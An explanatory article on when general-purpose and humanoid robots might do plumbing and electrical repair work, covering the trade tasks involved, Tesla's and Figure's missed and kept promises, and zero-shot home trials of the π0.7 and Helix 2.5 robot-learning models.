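# Forecasts of general-purpose and humanoid robots doing plumbing, electrical and repair work

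## What the work involves and what is being forecast

General-purpose robots are meant to do many unrelated tasks. Some have wheels and a pair of arms. Others are humanoid, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs, and are built to work in places made for people. Companies, researchers and forecasters have predicted when such robots will do the work of plumbers, electricians and repairers, which includes fixing a leak, wiring a socket or repairing a boiler in a building the robot has never been in. Their dates are far apart, partly because they disagree about the technology, but a good deal of the gap comes from people meaning different things by "do the work".

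Many people assume that these trades are safe from automation. In WHYY's *Why trade jobs like plumbing are safe from A.I*, an older public-radio story, the master plumber Roger Wakefield recalls that a friend steered him towards the trade in 1981 by saying robots would never be able to do it. This common belief rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is easy for people can be hard for machines.

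Plumbing and wiring are field work, done at changing sites that nobody has arranged for the worker. They also require a lot of manipulation, the roboticists' word for handling objects, which includes grasping, inserting, turning, cutting and joining. *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*, a profile in the US government's O*NET database of occupations, reports that 86% of respondents use their hands continually or almost continually. The figure in O*NET's *Electricians* is 96%. Two small jobs, described step by step, illustrate seven demands of the work: diagnosis, access to a tight space, force, touch, tools, parts that vary from house to house, and proof that the finished work is safe.

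### A leaking trap or valve under a sink

The trap is the bent piece of drain pipe below a sink, and it holds water that keeps sewer gas out of the room. A small shut-off valve sits next to it on the supply side. Either can leak onto the cabinet floor, so the job starts with finding out which one is leaking. A trap leaks when water goes down the drain, whereas the valve is always under pressure and can leak at any time. Richard Trethewey, the plumbing contractor of This Old House, a US home-improvement programme, looks for a film of oxidation on the outside of the valve, which means water has been getting out. A handle that turns stiffly, or turns fully without stopping the flow, is also a bad sign.

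If the trap is at fault, the repair is among the easiest in plumbing. Oatey's *How to Install a P-Trap*, a parts manufacturer's guide, rates it a beginner's job of under two hours. The worker closes the valve, puts a bucket underneath, loosens two nuts with a wrench and removes the old trap. The new one comes as a kit, but the horizontal tube that runs to the wall is too long for many sinks. The right length varies and can only be found by measuring at the sink, so the worker hangs the new bend on the sink's outlet, holds the tube against it, marks the tube and cuts it. The worker then fits the washers and nuts and tightens them until they are just snug, because excess force damages the fittings. Oatey gives no figure for how tight that is, so the worker judges it by feel, runs the water, looks for drips and tightens a little more if there are any.

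Poor access can make even this job difficult. The plumber in Fine Homebuilding's *Replace a trap, and add a cleanout* prefers climbing into the cabinet to kneeling in front of it. Using a handsaw in there leads to banged knuckles and elbows, and even a battery saw with a short blade is sometimes too big. In the worst spots, the plumber passes a cable with a loop at each end behind the pipe and pulls it back and forth until friction melts through the plastic. The joints in this version of the job are glued. The plumber lines them up by eye and holds them for 20 seconds while the glue sets, or 30 if the glue is new and tends to push the joint apart.

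Replacing the valve is harder. Family Handyman, a US do-it-yourself magazine, estimates about an hour for the installation and under $20 for materials, but a full day for the whole project. The first step is to work out how the old valve joins the pipe. A soldered valve has no flat faces where the copper enters, while a compression valve has a six-sided nut there that squeezes a brass ring onto the pipe. A threaded valve on galvanised steel is a reason to stop and hire a plumber, because the pipe may have rusted inside or the threads may have rotted.

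Next the worker shuts off the water to the whole house, turns down or switches off the water heater, and opens one tap low in the building and another higher up to drain the pipes. The main valve may be old and stuck. Trethewey advises against forcing it, because nothing else holds back the full pressure of the city water supply. So the worker has to use a lot of force on some fittings and recognise by feel the one where more force could flood the building.

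Removing a compression valve takes two wrenches, one on the valve body and one on the nut. Family Handyman advises turning the nut clockwise to loosen it, the reverse of the usual direction, because the nut faces the wall and the worker sees it from behind. Nikhil Krishnaswamy, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, told WHYY that left and right mean nothing for a pipe fitting until you know where the worker is relative to it.

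The worker then removes the old brass compression ring. Ideally it slides off with light pressure from pliers, since more force can distort the soft copper pipe. If the ring sticks, the worker saws partway through it at an angle, using short strokes and stopping before the blade reaches the copper, then twists a screwdriver in the cut until the ring breaks. A customer who left the old ring on got a slow drip and wrote to the plumbing company Roto-Rooter, whose *How Do I Remove The Old Brass Compression Ring?* recommends a special puller and warns that no method is easy. The worker places the new ring slightly forward of any dents the old one left, tightens the nut until it is snug, and gives it another half to three-quarters of a turn. The worker then turns the water back on and checks for leaks.

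Better parts can remove some of this difficulty. Family Handyman describes push-fit valves that go on without tools. They need a round, clean, squarely cut pipe that sticks out of the wall by at least an inch or so, which an old house may not have. Forecasters who assume fittings will stay the same could be too pessimistic, since manufacturers can redesign fittings as well as robots.

### A socket on an existing circuit

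Someone working under a sink can see most of the job, if awkwardly, but when an electrician adds a socket, most of what matters is hidden behind plaster or inside a wire.

Electricians have to check the existing wiring before they add to it. NICEIC's *Additions or alterations* (2019), guidance from a British certification body for electricians, explains that BS 7671, the UK wiring standard, allows additions only if the existing equipment is in adequate condition and the earthing and bonding (the connections that let a fault cut the power before it kills someone) are adequate too. If the bonding is missing, the electrician should not install a new socket and must tell the client why immediately. The rules also change. The standard's fourth amendment adds a chapter on storage batteries, among other things, according to Electrical Safety First's *IET & BSI publish Amendment 4 (2026) to BS 7671:2018*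 (2026). The standard still covers additions and alterations, according to FM Business Daily's *New Electrical Standards Published* (2026).

The checks are different under American rules. Family Handyman's *How to Add and Wire an Electrical Outlet* tells the reader to measure the box behind the socket that will feed the new one. A box that holds less than 18 cubic inches has to be replaced with a larger one. Most areas require a permit, and old fabric-covered wiring is a reason to call an electrician.

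An electrician proves that a wire is dead before touching it. NICEIC's *Safe isolation procedure and certification* (2019) gives four steps: identify the circuit and switch it off securely, check the voltage tester on a source known to be live, test the circuit, then check the tester on the live source again. The last step is needed because a broken tester gives the same reading as a dead wire.

*Cutting Boxes into Existing Walls and Ceilings*, by Litchfield and McAlister, describes how to fit an electrical box into an existing wall. The worker first uses a stud finder or makes a small exploratory hole to check for timber, water pipes and cables, and moves the box if a stud is in the way. An old plaster wall has lath, thin wooden strips that hold the plaster up. The worker drills more small holes to find the edges of the strips, scores the outline with a knife, chisels out the plaster, and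 saws the lath with partial cuts from alternate sides so that the surrounding plaster does not crack. Plasterboard is simpler, because the worker only has to trace the box, drive in a saw and cut slowly.

Running cable to the opening for a new socket has no equivalent on a workbench. In This Old House's *How to Add an Electrical Outlet*, the master electrician Allen Gallant does it in a house with a basement. He first drills a hole through the floor to mark the socket's position from below, and measures from that hole to find the right gap between the studs. He then drills down through the opening for the box into the basement with a long bit, and feeds a stiff, springy tape through the new hole. Once the cable is attached to the end of the tape, he pulls it up into the room. For part of this, the worker can't see the end of the tape or what it is catching on, and has to go by feel and sound.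 On one job, in a room with no basement below or attic above, the crew gave up on going through the wall and ran the cable around the room behind a decorative moulding.

Electrical connections are small and must be exact. In American wiring, the white wire goes to the silver screw, the black wire to the brass screw, and the bare copper wire wraps clockwise around the green screw. In the O*NET profile, 76% of electricians say being exact or accurate is extremely important.

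The last step is to prove that the socket is safe. Plugging in a lamp shows only that power arrives, since a lamp will light even if the socket has no working earth. In the UK, the paperwork for a socket added to an existing circuit is a Minor Works Certificate (Waltham Forest Council, 2023). SafetyCulture's template, *Minor Electrical Installation Works Certificate v49*, has spaces for the resistance of the conductors and of the insulation between them, polarity (whether the live and neutral are the right way round), the impedance of the path that fault current would take, and how fast the safety cut-out trips. It ends with a declaration made on behalf of a named firm. The measurements are probably the easiest part of the job to hand to a machine, but somebody has to be accountable for the declaration.

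### New construction and repair

Installing the same socket is simpler when the wall is open. Fine Homebuilding's *Adding an Electrical Outlet to an Existing Run* (2018) shows the job with the plasterboard off one side and calls this an ideal situation. The electrician still turns off the power, tests, mounts a box and joins wires, but doesn't have to make exploratory holes, deal with lath or pull cable blind through the cavity. New buildings offer the same access until the walls are closed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*, a US government guide to the occupation, says installation in new buildings is often less complicated than maintenance in existing ones because the wiring is easier to get at. Maintenance also involves finding the fault and reaching equipment that is sometimes in a difficult place.

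Repetition matters at least as much as access. A block of eighty new flats may have eighty identical bathrooms, with drawings, and with pipe and fittings from one supplier. A robot that has learned to work in the first bathroom has learned most of what it needs for the others, and the builder can alter the design to suit the machine. Old houses vary much more. One may have galvanised pipe, another knob-and-tube wiring (an obsolete system of separate wires on porcelain supports), and a third alterations made by a previous owner. Krishnaswamy told WHYY that if we tore down our buildings and rebuilt them to a plan that machines could navigate, robots could probably fix the plumbing in offices as soon as the builders had finished. He was illustrating how hard the work is, but new construction partly meets his condition.

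The distinction between new work and repair is not exact. Building sites have mud, ladders and weather, and they change from day to day. Replacing a trap in a five-year-old flat is closer to new work than to a repair in a Victorian terrace. O*NET's figures combine these kinds of work. They show that 21% of workers in its plumber profile are in cramped, awkward spaces every day and another 43% at least weekly, but the profile also covers pipefitters and sprinkler fitters, many of whom never work in a kitchen cupboard. Any claim that robots can "do plumbing" therefore needs to specify the kind of plumbing.

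### Who controls the robot

It also matters who controls the robot. An autonomous robot acts without a person controlling its movements. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, usually through cameras and some kind of hand controller. The draft robotics vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025), makes nearly the same distinction and adds a semi-autonomous mode, in which a program and a person supply the movements together and either can override the other. Viewers often cannot tell from a video alone which mode a robot is using. A teleoperated repair shows that the robot's arms and fingers are good enough for the job when a person controls them, but it doesn't show whether software could have done the same.

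Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. VLAs are attractive for trade work because, in principle, nobody has to program each job separately.

### Four milestones

"When will robots do plumbing?" can mean at least four things.

1. Demonstration: a robot completes one trade task under conditions its makers chose.
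2. Supervised job: a robot completes a real customer's job with a tradesperson present or in remote control.
3. Unattended service: customers can buy the job from a robot, with no tradesperson on site and none steering it.
4. Majority of jobs: robots do more than half of the jobs in a trade in some country.

An honest demonstration can still leave out most of the work. If a robot is told which nut to turn on a new plastic trap, mounted at chest height with no cabinet around it, the demonstration tests only force and touch. A supervised job includes the cabinet and the corrosion, but the tradesperson can still diagnose the problem, step in when the brass ring sticks, and sign for the result.

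Unattended service removes that person, so the robot's reliability matters more. Gallant's socket job has 16 steps. If a robot managed each with 98% reliability and could not recover from a mistake, it would finish the whole job about 72% of the time (0.98 multiplied by itself 16 times). To finish 99 jobs in 100, it would need about 99.94% reliability on every step. This calculation understates the robot's chances on steps it can safely retry, such as tightening a nut that drips, but not on steps where a mistake does immediate damage, such as drilling into a water pipe. The robot would also have to know when to refuse a job, and a firm would have to take responsibility for the work in places where the law calls for a licensed electrician, as it does in most US states.

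Two forecasters with the same expectations can seem to disagree by decades if they have different milestones in mind. To use invented numbers, suppose both expect a robot to replace a trap in its maker's test kitchen in two years, do paid jobs with a plumber watching in six, go out on jobs alone in fifteen, and do most plumbing jobs in some country in thirty-five. If a journalist asks when robots will be able to do plumbing, one might answer "two years", thinking of the test kitchen, while the other answers "thirty-five", thinking of the whole trade.

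The last milestone is also ambiguous because it depends on what counts as a job. Robots that work only on building sites might pass the halfway mark in a country that builds a lot if each bathroom in a new block of flats counts as one job, but they would have done none of the jobs if only repair calls count.

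## What robot companies have promised and what followed

Robot companies rarely say which of these milestones they mean. Their dates are usually for building a certain number of robots or delivering them to customers, mostly factories. Tesla has given dates for Optimus, its humanoid robot, since 2021, which is long enough to check them.

### Tesla's Optimus

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced Tesla's humanoid robot in August 2021. The company had no robot to show yet, so a dancer in a bodysuit stood in for it. Musk hoped to have a prototype the following year, and Tesla showed a walking one on stage in September 2022. He also described a machine that you could ask to pick up a bolt and attach it to a car with a wrench, but gave no date for this. That task is closer to a plumber's work than most of what he has promised since.

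In January 2025, Musk told investors that Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 robots that year, though several thousand was more likely. He was "confident they will do useful things" by the end of the year (Electrek, 2025). Musk said their first jobs would be dull ones inside Tesla, such as carrying sheet metal to the welding line. Outside sales might begin in the second half of 2026, he added, but he called that date a "very rough guess" (Fortune, 2025).

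During 2025, Tesla cut its target for the year to 5,000 robots. In October, the brokerage Longport relayed reports that Musk had abandoned that target too, mainly because of problems with the design of the hand. In January 2026, he admitted that no Optimus was doing useful work in Tesla's factories, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026).

Tesla intended V3, the third version of its Optimus robot, for mass production. In its January 2026 earnings report, the company promised to unveil V3 in the first quarter and start the first production line before the end of the year, according to TechYes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings*. Tesla did not unveil V3 that quarter, and in April Musk moved the date to "probably middle of this year". Tesla explained that competitors go through its videos frame by frame and copy what they can. That may be true, but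 nobody outside the company can check it.

Tesla stopped making its Model S and Model X cars in Fremont, California, and removed their production lines to make room for its Optimus robot. Musk told investors in April that robot production would begin there in late July or August. He refused to forecast output, saying that Optimus has about 10,000 parts that nobody has mass-produced before and that the line would go only as fast as the "least lucky, slowest, dumbest part". In July, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the line as under construction. Tesla planned to use the first robots to collect training data. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla was building several hundred a week by late September, but that the hands broke, suppliers could not keep up and the AI could not apply what it had learned to new situations.

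On 21 October 2026, Tesla confirmed in its third-quarter report that production of Optimus had started, and called the robots its first production-quality humanoids. 易 (2026) pointed out in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that the report left Optimus's production capacity blank and gave no figures for output, orders or sales. On the call that day, Musk told investors not to expect large sales in 2027.

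*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk said Tesla still had to solve problems with the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability, including making sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month of use. Musk expected Tesla to solve these around the end of 2027 and then start delivering robots to other companies for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or need to run around the clock. Tesla designed the Fremont line to make a million robots a year, and Musk thought it would take at least a year to reach that rate.

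Musk said much the same at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December. He expected a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027. *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) lists this as a target. Hale (2026) notes in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that Musk again did not say how many robots that would be.

Some accounts of the meeting give the wrong year. The headline of 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026), published on 5 December, puts production at scale in the fourth quarter of 2027, but the text gives the fourth quarter of 2026, which would have left Tesla less than four weeks. According to the article, V3 is eight months late and still has no release date.

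### Figure at BMW and in homes

Brett Adcock, the founder of Figure, a Californian start-up that makes humanoid robots, said in February 2025 that the company had brought its plans for home robots forward by two years and would begin early tests in homes before the end of the year. The promise was vague, since a single robot in an employee's kitchen with an engineer beside it could count as an early test. Figure has since tested its robots in 30 homes.

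Figure has reported more results from its factory work. Its second-generation robots worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them in a fixture for other robots to weld. Figure said in November 2025 that they had run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 parts and contributed to over 30,000 cars. That is about one part every 50 seconds. The total is still fairly small, since a single robot working ten-hour weekday shifts would reach 1,250 hours in 25 weeks.

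The BMW deployment took place in a working plant with a production schedule, which makes it much stronger evidence than a demonstration in Figure's own building. But the work had little in common with a repair call, because the same parts arrived in the same racks every day and the fixture didn't move. Figure's goal was to place more than 99% of parts correctly, which is respectable for loading metal. A robot that got each step of the 16-step socket job right 99% of the time, and couldn't recover from mistakes, would finish about 85% of sockets.

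### The companies' case

The best argument for humanoid robots has three parts. First, stairs, ladders, vans and hand tools already suit people, so a robot with roughly human proportions can use them without anyone rebuilding the house. Second, the companies want one model that can do every task. In February 2025 Figure introduced Helix, a vision-language-action model that uses a single set of network weights for all the robot's behaviours. Third, robots can share what they learn. If one learned to free a stuck ring on an unusual valve, the company could send that skill to every robot it has sold, whereas a plumber who worked it out might show an apprentice.

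In January 2025, Musk told investors that a humanoid robot probably has 1,000 times more uses than a car but might need only about ten times as much computing to train, according to the transcript in AllMind's *TSLA Q4 2024 Earnings Call*. Tesla could also train it for a few jobs first and add others later. If he is roughly right, robots that have the basic skills will need little extra training to learn new ones, and plumbing could follow factory work sooner than the difference between the two jobs suggests.

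In one respect, the case for a general-purpose robot is better in the trades than in a factory. A factory can install a separate machine for each task and run it for ten years, which a householder with a dripping valve can't do. Whatever comes to fix the valve has to climb the stairs and bring its own tools.

Still, a human-shaped robot would have some of the same trouble as a human plumber in the cramped space under a sink. Tesla also has no fleet of robots to share skills across. Its cars collect data while their owners drive, but to get similar data for Optimus, Lambert reports, the company plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. Tesla therefore has to pay for thousands of robots that earn nothing before it knows whether the method works.

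What robots practise matters too. According to 易's summary, Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI work, has described three other sources of data: robots watching factory staff, demonstrations by dedicated data-collection teams, and internet videos. Watching factory staff is of little use for learning to replace a corroded valve in a kitchen cupboard. The internet has plenty of videos of people doing that job, but they don't record how hard the person pulls on the wrench, and judging that force is much of the skill with an old valve.

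### What they have said about the trades

None of the dated targets above mentions plumbing, wiring or building repair. Musk tends to choose more glamorous examples of what Optimus will eventually do. In January 2025 his examples were playing the piano and threading a needle. In October 2025 he told investors that Tesla's robots could become the world's most advanced surgeons, as reported in The Nightly's *Elon Musk claims Tesla’s self-driving Optimus can solve world poverty*. Robots with those skills could presumably also do simple plumbing, so his vision seems to include the trades, but without a date.

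Tesla's robots will go to industrial sites first and to homes as output grows, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). Even then, home robots are more likely to start with laundry than with boiler repair.

Tesla's rivals have started in similar places. Electrek reported in its April article on Optimus that Boston Dynamics was shipping its Atlas robot to the factories of its owner, Hyundai, and that Agility Robotics' Digit robot was working in customers' warehouses and at a Toyota plant in Ontario. The employer controls the floor, the lighting and the parts at these sites.

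Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips and software that many robot makers depend on, told Channel 4 News in 2025 that building data centres would take hundreds of thousands of electricians, plumbers and carpenters. He was talking about construction over the next few years, so his remark doesn't contradict forecasts that robots will do this work later. It suggests that he wasn't counting on robots to wire these data centres.

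### How far to trust the dates

Companies have made promises about production, capability and autonomy. Production promises are the easiest to check, because somebody can count the robots, but they are the least informative about repair work, since a company can build a million robots that do it badly. Capability promises, such as Musk's "useful things", are vaguer, and a robot that carried sheet metal across a factory would fulfill that one. Autonomy promises matter most for a robot meant to work alone in a house, and they are the hardest for an outsider to verify. In October Musk promised a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks that Tesla had not programmed in advance. He complained that many impressive demonstrations by humanoid robots are scripted routines that would fail in the real world. He is right, and his video will deserve the same suspicion unless Tesla also publishes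 how often the robot failed.

Four of Tesla's promises are definite enough to measure. Where Musk gave a range of dates, the slip runs from the middle of it.

| Promise | Original date | Position in early December 2026 | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several thousand robots doing useful work | End of 2025 | Useful robots at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 | About 22 months |
| First sales to other companies | Second half of 2026 | Around the end of 2027 | About 15 months |
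| Unveiling of V3 | First quarter of 2026 | No date | At least 8 months |
| Start of the first production line | Before the end of 2026 | Running | None |

The average delay is about 11 months, or 15 excluding the production line. Both figures are minimums, because the three late promises are still unmet and could be delayed again. The first row compares two slightly different promises, since "at scale" may mean more than several thousand.

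Tesla's schedule put sales to other companies about 20 months away in January 2025 and still 14 months away in October 2026, 21 months later. Tesla had therefore covered six months of its schedule in 21 months, and at that rate the first outside customer would get a robot in late 2030. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, and a company with a working production line probably has fewer surprises ahead than one without. But it shows that "about a year away" is not, by itself, a reliable guide to when sales will start.

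Tesla's production targets could also slip. *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！* (克雷西, 2026) reports that a million robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, the compact gears in their joints, which is about six times current world production. Musk said at the December meeting that mass production is 10 to 100 times harder than making a prototype.

Promises are sometimes kept late, as with Tesla's driverless taxis. Musk has been making promises about autonomous driving for over a decade and has been far behind on them (Fortune, 2026). On a call in January 2025, he said that unsupervised driving would start in Austin by June, according to a summary in Fortune (2025). A year later, he said that Tesla was giving some paid rides there with no safety driver. By July 2026, Tesla listed unsupervised service in six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. The service was about seven months late by the 2025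 promise and years late by the early ones. Someone who dismissed every date Musk gave would have been right for a long time and then wrong, and the wording of the 2025 promise gave no sign that it was more reliable than the others.

Robot companies have strong incentives to make promises early. Tesla's operating profit fell by 56% in the third quarter of 2026, to $718 million, yet the stock market valued the company at about $1.68 trillion in early December. Investors are paying for things Tesla doesn't sell yet, and Musk says humanoid robots could eventually bring in about 80% of its revenue. His own pay also depends on these hopes. *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026) puts his disclosed pay for 2025 at about $158 billion. The share award he received that year has targets for Tesla's market value and for the delivery of a million robots, so he has a reason to build the robots as well as to talk about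 them.

These incentives make Musk's admissions more credible than his dates. He gains little by telling investors that the hand is still the main problem, that the AI architecture needs work, or that a robot might wear out in a month. A Tesla engineer's statement to analysts in October that custom gears still raised reliability concerns was probably better evidence about the prospects for robot plumbers than the delivery date Musk gave on the same call. Reliability matters more in a house than in a factory, because a factory that runs a thousand robots can keep a technician and spare hands nearby, while a robot that breaks a finger halfway through replacing a valve leaves the house with its water turned off.

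## Experiments with robot-learning models in unfamiliar homes

A repair robot would start almost every job in a building it had never been in. Researchers can test how robots handle unfamiliar buildings long before robot plumbers exist. Two companies published such tests in 2026, though neither attempted a repair. In April, Physical Intelligence, a company that trains AI models to control many kinds of robot, tried its π0.7 model in new kitchens and bedrooms, on a new robot body and with unfamiliar appliances. In September, Figure sent humanoid robots into 30 rented homes to pick up toys, fold towels and make beds.

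Both describe their results as zero-shot, which means that the test involved a place, an object or a task that was missing from the robot's training data. A robot that can fold an unfamiliar towel in an unfamiliar bedroom, after a lot of towel practice elsewhere, is useful, but it still can't do a chore it has never practised.

### How a VLA turns pictures into movements

π0.7 has about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a system that starts with up to four cameras: one facing forward, one on each wrist and, on some robots, one facing backwards. The network gets up to six frames of history from each camera, a second apart, so its visual memory goes back only a few seconds. It also gets the positions of the robot's joints and a written prompt.

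All of this goes into the backbone, a vision-language model with four billion parameters. Physical Intelligence started from Gemma 3, which Google had already trained on pictures and text, so the model didn't have to learn from scratch what a fridge looks like. Physical Intelligence then trained it further on robot data.

A smaller network called the action expert, with 860 million parameters, produces the movements. It starts with random numbers and corrects them in five rounds until they form a chunk of 50 small movements, which lasts one second on most of the company's robots. Because the start is random, the network can produce one of several good movements instead of their average. If half the recordings show a hand going around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average movement would knock the cup over. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the movements, then switches to a new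 chunk based on more recent pictures. Computing a chunk takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds on one high-end Nvidia chip.

Training adjusts the parameters, written θ, to achieve

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

Here *o* is what the robot has observed in the last *T* steps up to time *t*, *C* is the prompt, and *a* is the chunk of movements over the next *H* steps. The model assigns those movements a probability, π, and E is the average over the set of training recordings, *D*. In words, training makes the movements in the recordings as probable as possible, given what the robot saw and the instruction it had. (The action expert's training method maximises an approximation to this.)

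The formula doesn't measure whether the job got done, so a model trained on sloppy work will reproduce it. Engineers usually throw out bad recordings for this reason, but Physical Intelligence keeps them and describes their quality in the prompt. People score recordings from 1 to 5 and mark the robot's mistakes, and the length of each recording shows how fast the work was. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies a score of 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the recordings.

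Ai and colleagues tested these labels on laundry. They trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their folding data, with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as the data grew and its average quality fell, while more data could make the models without labels worse. If the same is true of plumbing, an apprentice's badly made joints would also be worth recording, as long as someone labeled them as bad.

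The prompt can also contain pictures. An instruction to open the fridge doesn't specify where to grip the handle, so a second network, with 14 billion parameters, generates images of what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later. The main model then produces movements to get from the current view to the generated one. The system generates new images every four seconds, or sooner if the instruction changes. For a repair, such an image could show where a wrench should go, but not reliably whether a nut is tight, because snug and loose nuts look much alike.

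A person can coach the robot through a task by telling it each step ("pick up the sweet potato", "open the air fryer"). Physical Intelligence can then use these instructions to train a high-level model that issues them without the coach. Nobody has to steer the robot's arms to produce the new training data. This could suit the trades well, because a plumber supervising a robot already knows the steps and could explain them without learning to operate it.

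### New kitchens, a new body and new appliances

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, they gave the robot three to six instructions in a row, for tasks such as tidying things away, using furniture or cleaning up a spill. π0.7 followed a high share of the instructions and did much better than the company's two previous models. However, this measure gives partial credit, so a robot that followed five out of six instructions would score 83%, whichever one it missed.

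Another test was closer to plumbing, where the backward-facing nut on a compression valve also requires reversing a usual action. In the training data, robots clearing a table had always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Ai and colleagues instructed the robot to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin. Older models struggled, because a model trained on only one behaviour in a scene tends to repeat it whatever the instruction. π0.7 followed the new instruction much more often. In a second reversed task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, it needed the drawn pictures to succeed.

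The clearest results come from a test in which Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. The company had collected no folding data on these arms, which are longer and much heavier than the ones it had used for most of its folding data. The model succeeded in 80% of trials. Ten experienced teleoperators, folding shirts with the same arms for the first time, succeeded in 80.6%. With partial credit, the operators scored slightly higher, at 90.9% against the model's 85.6%.

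The model also changed its technique. People operating the small arms had tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from above with the large arms, a method that suited those arms better. If skills transfer this way, a company could collect data on cheap arms and use it on strong ones, which would be useful for jobs such as loosening stuck valves.

The tie with the humans is limited evidence for two reasons. The operators had no practice on the new arms, and would presumably have improved after an afternoon. Shirt folding also tolerates larger errors than plumbing, where a drain pipe five inches out of place would leak. The scoring accepted a fold whose edge was within five inches of the right place, although a full success also needed a neat final result.

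The appliance tests came closest to a new task. Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. When simply asked to do it, the robot made a few false starts and finished only part of the job, according to the company's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better with step-by-step coaching. After several coached attempts, the company trained the high-level model on the coach's instructions. Across five new tasks, the robot then did roughly as well alone as with a coach.

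The company searched extensively for earlier examples of the air fryer and found two recordings of a robot closing one, plus some related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues concede that they can't be certain which tasks are absent from a collection this large. They argue that this matters little because they want the model to recombine old skills. That seems right for many jobs, but it makes the results harder to apply to plumbing. Kitchen data has many examples of pulling out a basket or turning a knob, but probably few of sawing partway through a brass ring without touching the copper underneath.

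According to Ai and colleagues, success rates are often above 90% on tasks the model has seen, and 60–80% on unseen tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The unseen tasks were mostly short, and the longest took about five minutes.

One of the familiar tasks involves the cupboard under a sink. The robot opens the door, moves the bin onto the kitchen floor, changes the bag and puts the bin back. This lets it do the difficult part in the open, whereas a plumber has to work on the sink's trap inside the cupboard.

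### Thirty rented homes

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes generalisation, the ability to do even a simple task in a new setting, as the biggest challenge in robotics. Brett Adcock, Figure's founder, called it the field's holy grail when he announced the company's test on 17 September 2026 (Adcock, 2026). Figure's earlier home videos were open to the objection that the robots had trained on data from the place where they were filmed. For the new test, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and collected no data in them beforehand.

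The robots ran Helix 2.5, a new version of Figure's model. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박, 2026) gives the fullest account of the rules. The homes were new to the model, and so were the toys, towels and bedding. Figure obtained these items before the trials and used an AI model, then people, to check that none had appeared in the training data for the chores. The robots used whatever sofas, beds and folding surfaces were in the home. Staff scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and messed up the beds in no fixed pattern.

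Figure had trained a separate version of the model for each of the three chores, using data from other places. It kept each version fixed across all 30 homes, with no further training between them. No single version could do all three chores, and Figure did not test any version on a fourth.

Each chore had 140 trials. Figure gave no partial credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. The robot had a minute for each toy, three minutes for each towel, and a minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet.

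| Chore | What the robot had to do | Successes | Without pretraining on human behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | Place two pillows and both top corners of the duvet, and flatten the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding towels | Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | Put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
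| All three | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure reports the last result as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) describes the evaluation as blind, presumably meaning that the scorers did not know which model they were watching. Figure still chose the homes and chores and ran the trials.

These rules are strict by the standards of robot videos, and Figure deserves credit for publishing the failures. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robots failed nearly half the time and that useful work needs reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, another robotics founder, takes generalisation to mean that a system works every time in a new place, and concluded that Helix 2.5 does not generalise at all.

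Zhao has the better argument. Ensslen's definition combines how much worse the robot does in a strange house with how often it succeeds anywhere. Figure has some evidence about the effect of a strange house. It compared Helix 2.5 with the previous version, Helix 02, which had trained on data from the place where Figure tested it. Helix 2.5 had a similar success rate in homes it had never been in, with half as much data for the chore. That suggests the strange houses were not the main cause of the failures, and that folding four towels in a row is still hard for these robots wherever they are. To confirm this, Figure would have to test Helix 2.5 in a home where it had trained.

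Sunday Robotics has reported much higher reliability than Figure. Its ACT-2 model folded 778 garments in 785 autonomous attempts, or 99.1%. Each attempt involved one garment, whereas Figure's robot had to handle four towels in a row correctly and put them all in the basket. At 99.1% per garment, Sunday's robot would fold four in a row about 96% of the time, still far above Figure's 62%, but the garments and conditions also differed.

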